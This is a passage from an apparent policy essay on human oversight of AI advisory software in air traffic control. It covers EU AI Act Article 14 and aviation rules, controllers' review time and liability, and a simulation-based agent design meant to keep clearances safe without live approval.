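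It also doesn't apply directly to air traffic control software. The Act leaves AI in civil aviation largely to EU aviation safety law, and its list of high-risk uses in critical infrastructure includes road traffic but not air traffic. But Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the Commission has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules for AI safety components. Those requirements, in Chapter III, Section 2, include Article 14, and EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to that section.

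"Take into account" leaves more freedom than "apply", so the aviation rules can adapt Article 14 to control rooms and could add a time requirement. Article 14 arguably implies one already, because a person who has no time to override a system is not able to override it. But a controller or union would struggle to enforce that reading until the aviation rules are in place.

A more specific rule could be modeled on EUROCONTROL's existing guidelines for the short-term conflict alert, which call for enough warning to cover the whole response. A rule for advisories could require the same, with review times measured in the heaviest traffic for which the provider wants approval. It could also set the share of reviews that must fit within the available time, for example 95%, and specify what the software does in the remaining cases.

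### Responsibility without time to judge

In the record, an approval looks like a decision. If a controller accepts an advisory to turn an aircraft and two aircraft then lose separation, an investigator can easily identify who approved the turn, but will have much more difficulty telling whether that person had time to judge it.

Gaube and colleagues say that overseers need enough understanding to recognise when they should act, and enough control to do so. A controller who gets an advisory while handling two other alerts may have the authority to reject it but no chance to find out that he should, which is a reason not to blame him alone. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can then shift responsibility for a failure from designers or managers to the overseer, who becomes a scapegoat. They cite M. C. Elish, who in 2019 called such people "moral crumple zones", after the part of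 a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

IFATCA, the controllers' federation, goes further with a policy that controllers should not be liable for a loss of separation caused by an automated system's resolution advisory, or for incidents caused by inaccurate data they could not check. This would protect the controller with two other alerts but, read literally, it would also protect one who had eight minutes, no other tasks and an obvious conflict on the screen.

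The usual reply is that a licensed person must remain accountable for the traffic. Pilots need to know whose instructions they are following, and the state uses the licence to make sure that person is competent. People may also give approvals carelessly if nobody has to answer for them. Sharing responsibility carries a risk too. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system, they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

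This reply is a good argument for having one controller in charge of each aircraft, but not for putting all the blame on that controller, because a person can be accountable for explaining a decision without being the only one at fault. The provider chose the traffic limit, the manufacturer chose the look-ahead time, and the regulator accepted both. If those choices left 20 seconds for a check that takes 30, all three could have worked this out beforehand with the arithmetic used in the time budget, while the controller could do little about it during the shift.

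A fair investigation would therefore compare the time the controller had with the time a competent controller needs. If the controller had eight minutes and a light workload, approving a plainly bad turn was mostly the controller's error. The main question is different if only a minute was left and other alerts were waiting: why did the design rely on the controller's approval? Many cases will fall between these two, and investigators will disagree about them.

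To make that comparison, investigators need to know when the advisory appeared, which other tasks were waiting and when the controller responded. Gaube and colleagues note that control systems log controllers' actions and voice communications. Those logs indicate workload well but don't show what the controller was looking at. An approval after three seconds can also look careless in the logs even if the controller had already planned the same turn. If managers start to judge people by review time, controllers may wait a few seconds before clicking, which uses up warning time without improving the check.

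EASA has not settled "who remains responsible" under advanced automation, which its paper for the conference lists as a question for authorities to ask. Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation* reports that industry respondents rated their acceptance of AI at an average of 4.4 out of 7 and named accountability and the loss of human skills among their concerns.

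### When nobody foresaw the situation

Checks outside live traffic have the most difficulty with situations that no tester thought of. Suppose a regulator has allowed software to send turn instructions without a controller's approval, after tests with strong winds, slow pilots and lost radio contact. A storm then closes half the sector. An airliner there loses cabin pressure, and its crew start an emergency descent at 5,000 feet a minute without waiting for a clearance. The testers may have tried a storm and an emergency descent separately but not together.

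The airliner descends 1,000 feet every 12 seconds, so it would be almost 1,500 feet lower by the time a controller had reviewed one advisory at the 1992 pace. Having him approve each of the software's turns would therefore not help much either. He can do things the software may not be able to, such as ask the crew what they intend or warn other pilots, but he needs to be free to do so and to know roughly where the other aircraft are.

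The best that testers can do beforehand is make sure that ordinary clearances stay safe when nobody acts. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental agent called Mallard that takes this approach, simulating each plan before sending any instructions. It simulates all the aircraft in the sector for up to an hour ahead, varying the wind and the pilots' response times. It also tests what would happen if radio contact failed and every aircraft followed its last clearance for 15 minutes. If any of these runs ends in a loss of separation, Mallard changes the plan and simulates all the traffic again.

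This is close to the technique that the trainee course teaches and that Hawk and Falcon failed to show. It would also ease the time pressure. If clearances stay safe for 15 minutes, a controller who reaches an advisory two or three minutes late loses some efficiency but little safety. It would probably also mean more level-offs and longer routes, because an aircraft at 480 knots covers 120 nautical miles in 15 minutes, and many sectors are narrower than that.

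Mallard makes the search manageable by assuming that aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes, with spare lanes 3.5 nautical miles to either side. It chooses from a list of strategies based on experts' reasoning. It also records which manoeuvre each instruction belongs to and what triggered it, so an auditor could find out why an aircraft turned. So far, Kent and colleagues report only walkthroughs with UK controllers and initial tests in simplified scenarios, so nobody knows how well the design would work in heavy traffic.

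This protection would fail for the airliner in the example, because it is no longer following its clearance. Designers can prepare for such cases without listing every cause. They could make the software alert the controller and stop sending routine changes nearby whenever an aircraft leaves its cleared level or route. That rule would cover a loss of cabin pressure, a misheard instruction and a pilot avoiding a storm. It would not cover a wrong altitude report that looked normal, because the reported altitude would match the expected one. Someone could discover that error only from another source, such as a pilot's report.

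An audit could then trace the wrong report and help prevent a repeat, but only after the first aircraft had encountered the problem. So a provider that replaces live approval with tests and audits still needs a controller who can step in, even if the controller no longer reviews each turn. Before approving the system, regulators could require the provider to show in a simulator that controllers can take over at the highest permitted traffic level after a failure they have not rehearsed. The longer controllers needed to understand the situation, the lower the traffic limit would be.
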